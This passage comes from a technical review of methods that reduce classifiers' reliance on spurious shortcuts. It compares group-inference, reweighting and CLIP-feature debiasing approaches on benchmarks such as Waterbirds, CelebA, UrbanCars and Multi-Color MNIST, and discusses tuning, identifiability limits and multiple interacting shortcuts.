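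This explanation is probably incomplete, because Liu and colleagues also used the code released with LfF. They searched over the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and LfF's amplification setting $q$, and they stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, with the same code and network, their score fell to 24.4%, below that of Seo and colleagues. Tuning alone can therefore produce a difference of this size.

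The stopping point may matter most. On the version of CelebA that Zhao and colleagues used, LfF lost more than 20 points of unbiased accuracy after its best epoch and ended at 61.0%. Seo and colleagues got a similar result from LfF, 59.46%, after a long run with fixed settings. But the two studies used different versions of the data, and nobody seems to have varied only the stopping point in Seo and colleagues' setup.

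Some of their other LfF results suggest a problem other than reliance on the usual shortcut. On the tasks of recognizing bangs and straight hair, LfF's unbiased accuracy was about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing or from a model that relied only on gender. LfF may have overcorrected and learned the reverse correlation. The implementation must have worked at least partly, since it improved on the baseline for Waterbirds.

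Tuning can also effectively disable LfF. On CivilComments, the search by Liu and colleagues selected $q = 0.00001$, which makes the "biased" network practically an ordinary one that no longer supplies useful weights. This is consistent with LfF scoring only 1.4 points above ERM on that dataset.

### Clustering heat maps on small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. They tested whether an automatic tool could supply the group labels that DFR and group DRO need, but they didn't include JTT or LfF. For most of their datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in the smallest groups. The networks started from random weights.

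Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) first calculates a heat map for each image, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the network's decision. It then clusters these maps. For example, if a network recognizes some smiling faces by the mouth and others by a watermark, the maps should form two clusters. SpRAy groups images by which parts the network relied on, while clustering methods such as Seo and colleagues' group them by their features.

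It worked almost perfectly on synthetic images of squares, where the shortcut was background brightness. On portraits with a watermark that was faint for one class and bold for the other, it put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only 6 of them belonged there, and the true group had 10. When the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, Delzer and Bender couldn't obtain usable labels.

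Even the successful cases needed a lot of human help. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They could judge which plots looked right because they already knew the shortcut, and they doubt that a developer without this knowledge would have found the same groups.

Some of the apparent failures may have been discoveries of unknown shortcuts. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the hospital's typical colour was the intended shortcut, SpRAy instead found images with a black bar, all in the healthy class. In the hair colour task, it grouped portraits by background colour. Both findings would interest a developer looking for unknown shortcuts, but they don't help a method that researchers score on hospital or gender.

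The table shows unbiased accuracy on two medical tasks, with true group labels and with labels from SpRAy. Follicles is a set of microscope images in which the size of an ovarian follicle is a shortcut for its stage of development:

| Method | Camelyon17, true labels | Camelyon17, SpRAy | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.4% | – | 72.5% | – |
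| DFR | 81.8% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 81.0% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

The inferred labels preserve some of the improvement in unbiased accuracy, but they can reduce worst-group accuracy. On Camelyon17, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with labels inferred by SpRAy.

Tuning was unreliable even with correct group labels. When a group has only two validation images, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes unbiased accuracy by 12.5 points. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on the group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so about five of 20 such models would get a perfect score. Follicles has more validation images, but Delzer and Bender still selected a model with 76.6% test accuracy for one method when a nearly identical setting would have given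 81.1%.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) performed best overall, with the highest unbiased accuracy in six of nine tests. It edits images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. CFKD needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, so it had learned the task without the shortcut. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study tests DFR and group DRO independently, but not CFKD.

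## Unidentifiable groups and multiple shortcuts

The clustering tool that Delzer and Bender tested on the Camelyon17 tissue images found a black bar instead of the hospital's typical colour. More careful clustering might not have helped, because images and class labels alone don't determine which predictive feature is the shortcut. The problem is harder with several shortcuts, because a method that removes one can make another more harmful.

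### Two tasks with the same training data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this limit and illustrate it with a two-class version of Colored MNIST. Each image shows a digit in red or green. The shape matches the label on 75% of images and the colour on 85%, independently within each class. Among 10,000 images, the four combinations are:

| Shape | Colour | Images |
|---|---|---|
| matches the label | matches the label | 6,375 |
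| matches | doesn't match | 1,125 |
| doesn't match | matches | 2,125 |
| doesn't match | doesn't match | 375 |

Two different processes produce exactly these counts:

- **Shape is the task.** The label follows the shape, but 25% of labels are wrong. The colour matches the label on 80% of images from one source and 90% from another, which averages to 85%.
- **Colour is the task.** The label follows the colour, but 15% of labels are wrong. The shape matches the label on 80% of images from one source and 70% from another, which averages to 75%.

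A method that receives only images and labels gets the same data in both cases, so it has to return the same classifier. A classifier that ignores colour is right for the first task and wrong for the second. The general theorem covers any dataset whose spurious features are related to the label. Some other process always generates the same inputs and labels but has a different set of core features, including some that were spurious before. (Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the label.)

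Knowing the source of each image resolves the ambiguity, because only the core feature is equally reliable in both sources. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every source, or *environment*. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) tries to do the same without source labels. It trains an ordinary model, then splits the training samples into two environments so that the relation between the model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them.

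Lin and colleagues tried these methods on both tasks. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label on only 10% of images:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the task | Test accuracy, colour is the task |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with source labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL removes colour in both tasks, and LfF mostly keeps it in both. Only IRM, which has the extra labels, does well on both. Testing EIIL on the first task alone would suggest that it works almost perfectly.

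The limit is less severe on most of the benchmarks, because the core feature there matches nearly every label and the shortcut only about 95% of them. The rule "trust the more reliable feature" would pick the core feature in those cases. But this rule is also an extra assumption, and it fails in the example above when shape is the task, because colour is more reliable. The error-based methods instead assume that a network learns the shortcut first. Lin and colleagues accept such assumptions but want researchers to state them openly.

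### Which inferred groups are usable

Inferred groups can also fail if they don't meet two conditions derived in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies methods like EIIL, which infer groups and then penalize features whose relation to the label changes between groups.

The first condition, *falsity exposure*, requires every predictive shortcut to change its relation to the label between groups. Formally, for any function $h$ of the spurious features,

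$$P(y \mid h, g) = P(y \mid h, g') \;\text{ for all groups } g, g' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(y \mid h) = P(y)$$

A function of the spurious features may keep a constant relation to the label only if it carries no information about the label.

*Label balance*, the other condition, requires the same class proportions in every group. Suppose a core feature is right on 90% of the samples in each of two classes. In a balanced group, a sample that this feature assigns to class 0 has a 90% chance of belonging there. But on MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that EIIL's first group had 2.87 samples of one class for each sample of the other, and its second group had 0.17. With those ratios, the feature's assignments to that class would be right 96% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The training penalty would treat the feature as unstable, although its accuracy on each class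 is the same in both groups.

A second shortcut can violate the first condition. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 samples with balanced classes, where colour matches the label on 90% of samples and a small patch matches it on 80%, independently within each class. A biased model follows the colour whenever the two disagree, so EIIL puts the 900 colour-aligned samples in one group and the other 100 in another. The patch matches the label on 720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100, or 80% of each group, so the penalty can't distinguish it from a core feature. Chen and colleagues prove that the best classifier under this penalty still uses the patch.

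They built a dataset of this kind, Patched-Colored MNIST, on which label noise limits a shortcut-free classifier to about 75% accuracy. ERM and EIIL both scored 50.6% when models were selected on ordinary validation data. Replacing EIIL's inferred groups with the exact split it is meant to infer gave 50.7%, so inferring those groups more accurately would not have helped.

The proposed method, SCILL, uses the biased model's output to divide the samples more finely. It splits them at the median output and keeps splitting until the output no longer differs much between the classes within each group. It then weights the samples so that all groups have the same class proportions. SCILL reached 62.5%, but only 51.0% without the weights. On HANS, a test set of misleading sentence pairs, it scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. The biased model in that experiment used hand-crafted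 features of the sentences, so a person had already chosen the kind of shortcut to look for. The theoretical guarantee also requires a biased model that uses only spurious features, so it again relies on the assumption about what a network learns first.

### Information from outside the training labels

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an *auxiliary variable*: something recorded with each sample, such as the time or place of a photograph. It works under two conditions:

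1. Once the core features are known, the variable says nothing more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some split of the data based on the variable changes that feature's relation to the label.

ZIN learns the split and the classifier together. A small network $\rho$ assigns samples to $K$ environments using only the auxiliary variable. The objective is

$$\min_{f,\,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\, f_1,\dots,f_K}\; R(f,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(f,\Phi) - R_k(f_k,\Phi)\big]$$

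where $\Phi$ extracts the features, $R$ is the average loss and $R_k$ is the contribution from environment $k$. The classifier $f$ serves all environments, and each $f_k$ serves only one. If $\Phi$ contains a shortcut that is more reliable in one environment than in another, the specialized classifiers beat the shared one and the sum becomes positive. The network $\rho$ looks for the split that makes this sum as large as possible.

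One experiment tested smile recognition in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut and up to seven other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", as auxiliary variables. The lowest accuracy across the test environments was 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

A poorly chosen auxiliary variable helps less. When models trained on satellite data from other continents classified land cover in Africa, accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate violating the first condition, because it helps to predict land cover directly. So a developer using ZIN doesn't need group labels, but does need to know roughly how the auxiliary variable relates to the label. A split based on the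 training labels also violates the first condition, which rules out EIIL's way of assigning samples.

A second dataset can replace the auxiliary variable. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, introduce GIC, which compares the training data with data that have a different mix of groups. It trains a classifier whose output $\hat{s}$ should behave like the spurious attribute, by minimizing

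$$H(y, \hat{s}) - \gamma\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{s})\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low if $\hat{s}$ predicts the label in the training data. The second term rewards an output whose relation to the label changes between the datasets. On Waterbirds, the background predicts the bird in the training images but not in the balanced validation set, so it does well on both terms. The bird itself does well only on the first. If the comparison data have no labels, GIC compares image features instead.

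Han and Zou used the validation sets for comparison, then trained the final model on blends of images from different inferred groups. With labels for the comparison data, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Removing those labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Waterbirds and did not change it on CelebA. Blending images by their true groups instead gave 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. These are good results, but Han and Zou used group labels to choose the stopping epoch, and the Waterbirds validation set is unusually informative for comparison.

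GIC can also create its comparison data by resampling the training set according to an ERM model's errors, with similar reported accuracy. This is convenient, but the resampled data adds no information beyond the training images and labels, so the theoretical limit applies again. In this case GIC, like JTT, depends on the model's errors being a good guide to the shortcut.

### How removing one shortcut exposes another

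*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for training classifiers to tell urban cars from country cars. Urban cars usually appear on city backgrounds next to objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars on rural backgrounds next to animals. The two shortcuts, background and nearby object, each match the class in 95% of the 8,000 training images, so both conflict with it in only about 20 images.

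Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which every feature adds to or subtracts from a score. The classifier is right if the score is positive. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background 4 and the object 3:

| What conflicts with the label | Score with both shortcuts | Score after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
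| Object | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Removing the background raises the lowest score from −5 to −1. But the classifier now misclassifies images with the wrong object, which it used to get right because the background outweighed the object. This can happen even if the classifier relies no more on the object than before, because it has lost a second shortcut that indicated the correct class for those images. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can ruin the accuracy of another group. Not every shortcut has to be removed, since the core feature only has to outweigh those that remain.

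Real networks show the same pattern. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut alongside the background, then edited the training images to remove one or both. Removing only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted from 97.3% to 93.5%. With both removed, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%. On UrbanCars, JTT closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds, but the gap for unusual objects widened to 16.4 points. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM, so a wider gap for one shortcut doesn't necessarily mean a worse classifier.

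When a network uses several shortcuts, each can also make the others harder to detect. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts, randomizing one rarely changed a prediction because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight.

### Two colours at once

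Multi-Color MNIST has a separate colour on the left and right of each digit's background, and both usually match the digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues compared several methods on it:

| Method | Both match | Only left colour conflicts | Only right colour conflicts | Both conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 30.3% | 97.2% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 98.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
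| EIIL | 100.0% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 10.9% | 69.7% |
| BISE | 100.0% | 44.5% | 88.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| BISE, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 71.1% | 97.5% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

The ordinary network relies on the left colour, and LfF almost perfectly reverses this. It upweights images in which the left colour conflicts with the digit. The right colour matches the digit in most of those images, so the second network probably learns the right colour instead of the digit. A developer who knew only about the left colour would see accuracy on left-conflicting images rise from 30.3% to 98.6% and think the problem was solved.

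When both colours conflict, BISE without fine-tuning reaches 7.7% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning raises this to 13.7%, but the best method in the comparison that doesn't use unbiased data reaches 24.1%. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that their subnetworks have trouble separating biases that interact.

The average over the four groups can be misleading here. The mask that Nahon and colleagues' method learns from unbiased data scores between 34% and 40% in every group. Its average of 36.4% is the lowest in the comparison, but its worst-group accuracy is the highest.

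Clustering looks more stable on CelebA, where Seo and colleagues' BPA model kept a high average accuracy over eight group definitions, most of which combined gender with another attribute. With eight clusters per class, BPA can give different weights to all four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, while an error set only divides the samples into two groups.

But that experiment doesn't contradict the results on UrbanCars and Multi-Color MNIST. The second attributes in CelebA were not chosen to be nearly as predictive as a background colour, and a high average over groups can hide one bad group. The experiment shows that BPA tolerates several attributes, but it doesn't show that BPA can remove two strong shortcuts.

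### Ranking samples by how many shortcuts they contain

Dividing samples into "aligned" and "conflicting" is too crude when an image can follow one shortcut and violate another. Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, rank the samples of each class instead, from those with the most spurious features to those with the fewest. The ranking comes from a network that trains on a shrinking dataset:

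1. Give each sample the weight $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of its correct label and $\beta$ is a constant. Easy samples therefore count more, much as in LfF's biased network.
2. Train on the weighted samples.
3. When a sample's $p$ passes a threshold, add it to the ranking and remove it from training for good.
4. Repeat, and put any samples that are left at the end of the ranking.

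In an ideal run on UrbanCars, the network first learns the background and removes 3,800 of the 4,000 urban cars. About 190 of the remaining 200 still have a typical urban object. The network can't use the background any more, so it learns the object next and removes them, leaving about 10 cars that conflict with both shortcuts.

The real ranking is close to this, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Removing learned samples without using the weights gave 0.79, while ranking samples by when an ordinary network learned them gave only 0.12. An ordinary network keeps using the background while it learns the object, so the two phases overlap.

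Sebra then trains a classifier with a contrastive loss, which moves an image's features towards those of later-ranked images in its class and away from those of images with the same rank, which probably share its shortcuts. Sebra's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 73.8%, compared with 33.2% for ERM, 35.6% for LfF and 33.3% for JTT. Group DRO, which used labels for both shortcuts, reached 75.7%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiling and the shortcuts were age and gender, Sebra reached 65.3% and ERM 36.0%.

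These figures may overstate the lead over the older methods. Kappiyath and colleagues tuned all methods on a small validation set with group labels, yet group DRO scored only 37.9% on the CelebA task despite having labels for both attributes. JTT's 33.3% on UrbanCars is also less than half the 71.2% that Alavi measured. Sebra also assumes that harder samples contain fewer spurious features, so it would probably rank a mislabeled ordinary image near the end, among the samples it treats as most valuable.

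### Naming the shortcut in words

Developers now often freeze a large pretrained network such as CLIP and train only a small classifier on its features. Because CLIP connects images with text, they can describe a suspected shortcut in words and remove the matching direction from the features. A language model can generate the description from the class names, so nobody has to label images.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars. They classified images in two ways, with a linear classifier trained on the features and by comparing the features with those of a caption for each class. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both shortcuts conflict:

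| Method | Source of the shortcut's name | Linear classifier | Caption comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| PRISM | language model | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM | true shortcuts | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| PRISM-mini | language model | 11.29% | 6.45% |
| PRISM-mini | true shortcuts | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| RoboShot | language model | 8.06% | 0.00% |
| FairerCLIP | developer | 8.06% | 58.06% |
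| SEM | none needed | – | 61.29% |
| Mertia and colleagues | none needed | 81.18% | 81.18% |

With a linear classifier, all three methods that use a language model do much worse than no debiasing. A language model can predict that country cars appear on country roads, but it has little basis for predicting that the urban cars have a fire hydrant pasted next to them. Wrong shortcut names are only part of the problem, since PRISM and PRISM-mini improve when given the true shortcuts but stay well below 38.71%.

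Mertia and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's features. The directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other, which the classifier can use. Overall accuracy falls too, so removing both may also remove information about the cars.

In the last column, CLIP without debiasing gets every image in the worst group wrong, and FairerCLIP and SEM improve on it by about 60 points. So naming a shortcut doesn't always fail, and the result can depend heavily on how the final classifier works.

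Their alternative starts from pairs of car images that belong to different classes but that CLIP places very close together. Such images probably share a feature that doesn't define the class. UrbanCars has 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, and 18.1% of them share a background type or an object type. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do, and almost half share both. When two images from different classes share a shortcut feature, one of them must conflict with that shortcut, so the search finds conflicting images even when the number of shortcuts is unknown.

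The method then learns a matrix $W$ that transforms all features. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the transformation, $\mathcal{P}$ the similar pairs from different classes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \max(0,\, s_{ij} - m_{\text{push}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}} \max(0,\, m_{\text{pull}} - s_{ij})$$

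The first part pushes the similar pairs apart until their similarity drops to $m_{\text{push}}$, and the second pulls the dissimilar pairs together until their similarity reaches $m_{\text{pull}}$. Both parts are necessary. In one run with a linear classifier, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with both parts, 48.39% with only the first and 6.45% with only the second.

The paper's main results table confirms the 81.18%, as an average over three runs, for both ways of classifying. The linear result looks solid, but the caption result is shakier, because a single run in the supplement reached only 66.13%. The scores are also coarse. All the single-run figures are multiples of 1/62, so the worst group probably has just 62 test images, and PRISM's 3.23% would be two of them. (The same table also lists 81.18% as the *overall* accuracy of the plain linear classifier. The supplement gives 83.87%,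 which fits the gap of 45.16 points that the text reports.)

This method also assumes that similar images from different classes resemble each other because of a shortcut. If many urban and country cars had nearly the same body, the closest pairs might share the car's shape, and pushing them apart would help less. The gains are also smaller where there is only one shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 73.67% to 80.01%.

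The choice of pretrained network mattered about as much as the debiasing. On UrbanCars, a plain linear classifier reached 62.90% with features from SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, and 80.65% with features from DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. The DINOv3 result was almost the same as the result with debiased CLIP features, and the new method raised it by only 3.22 points.
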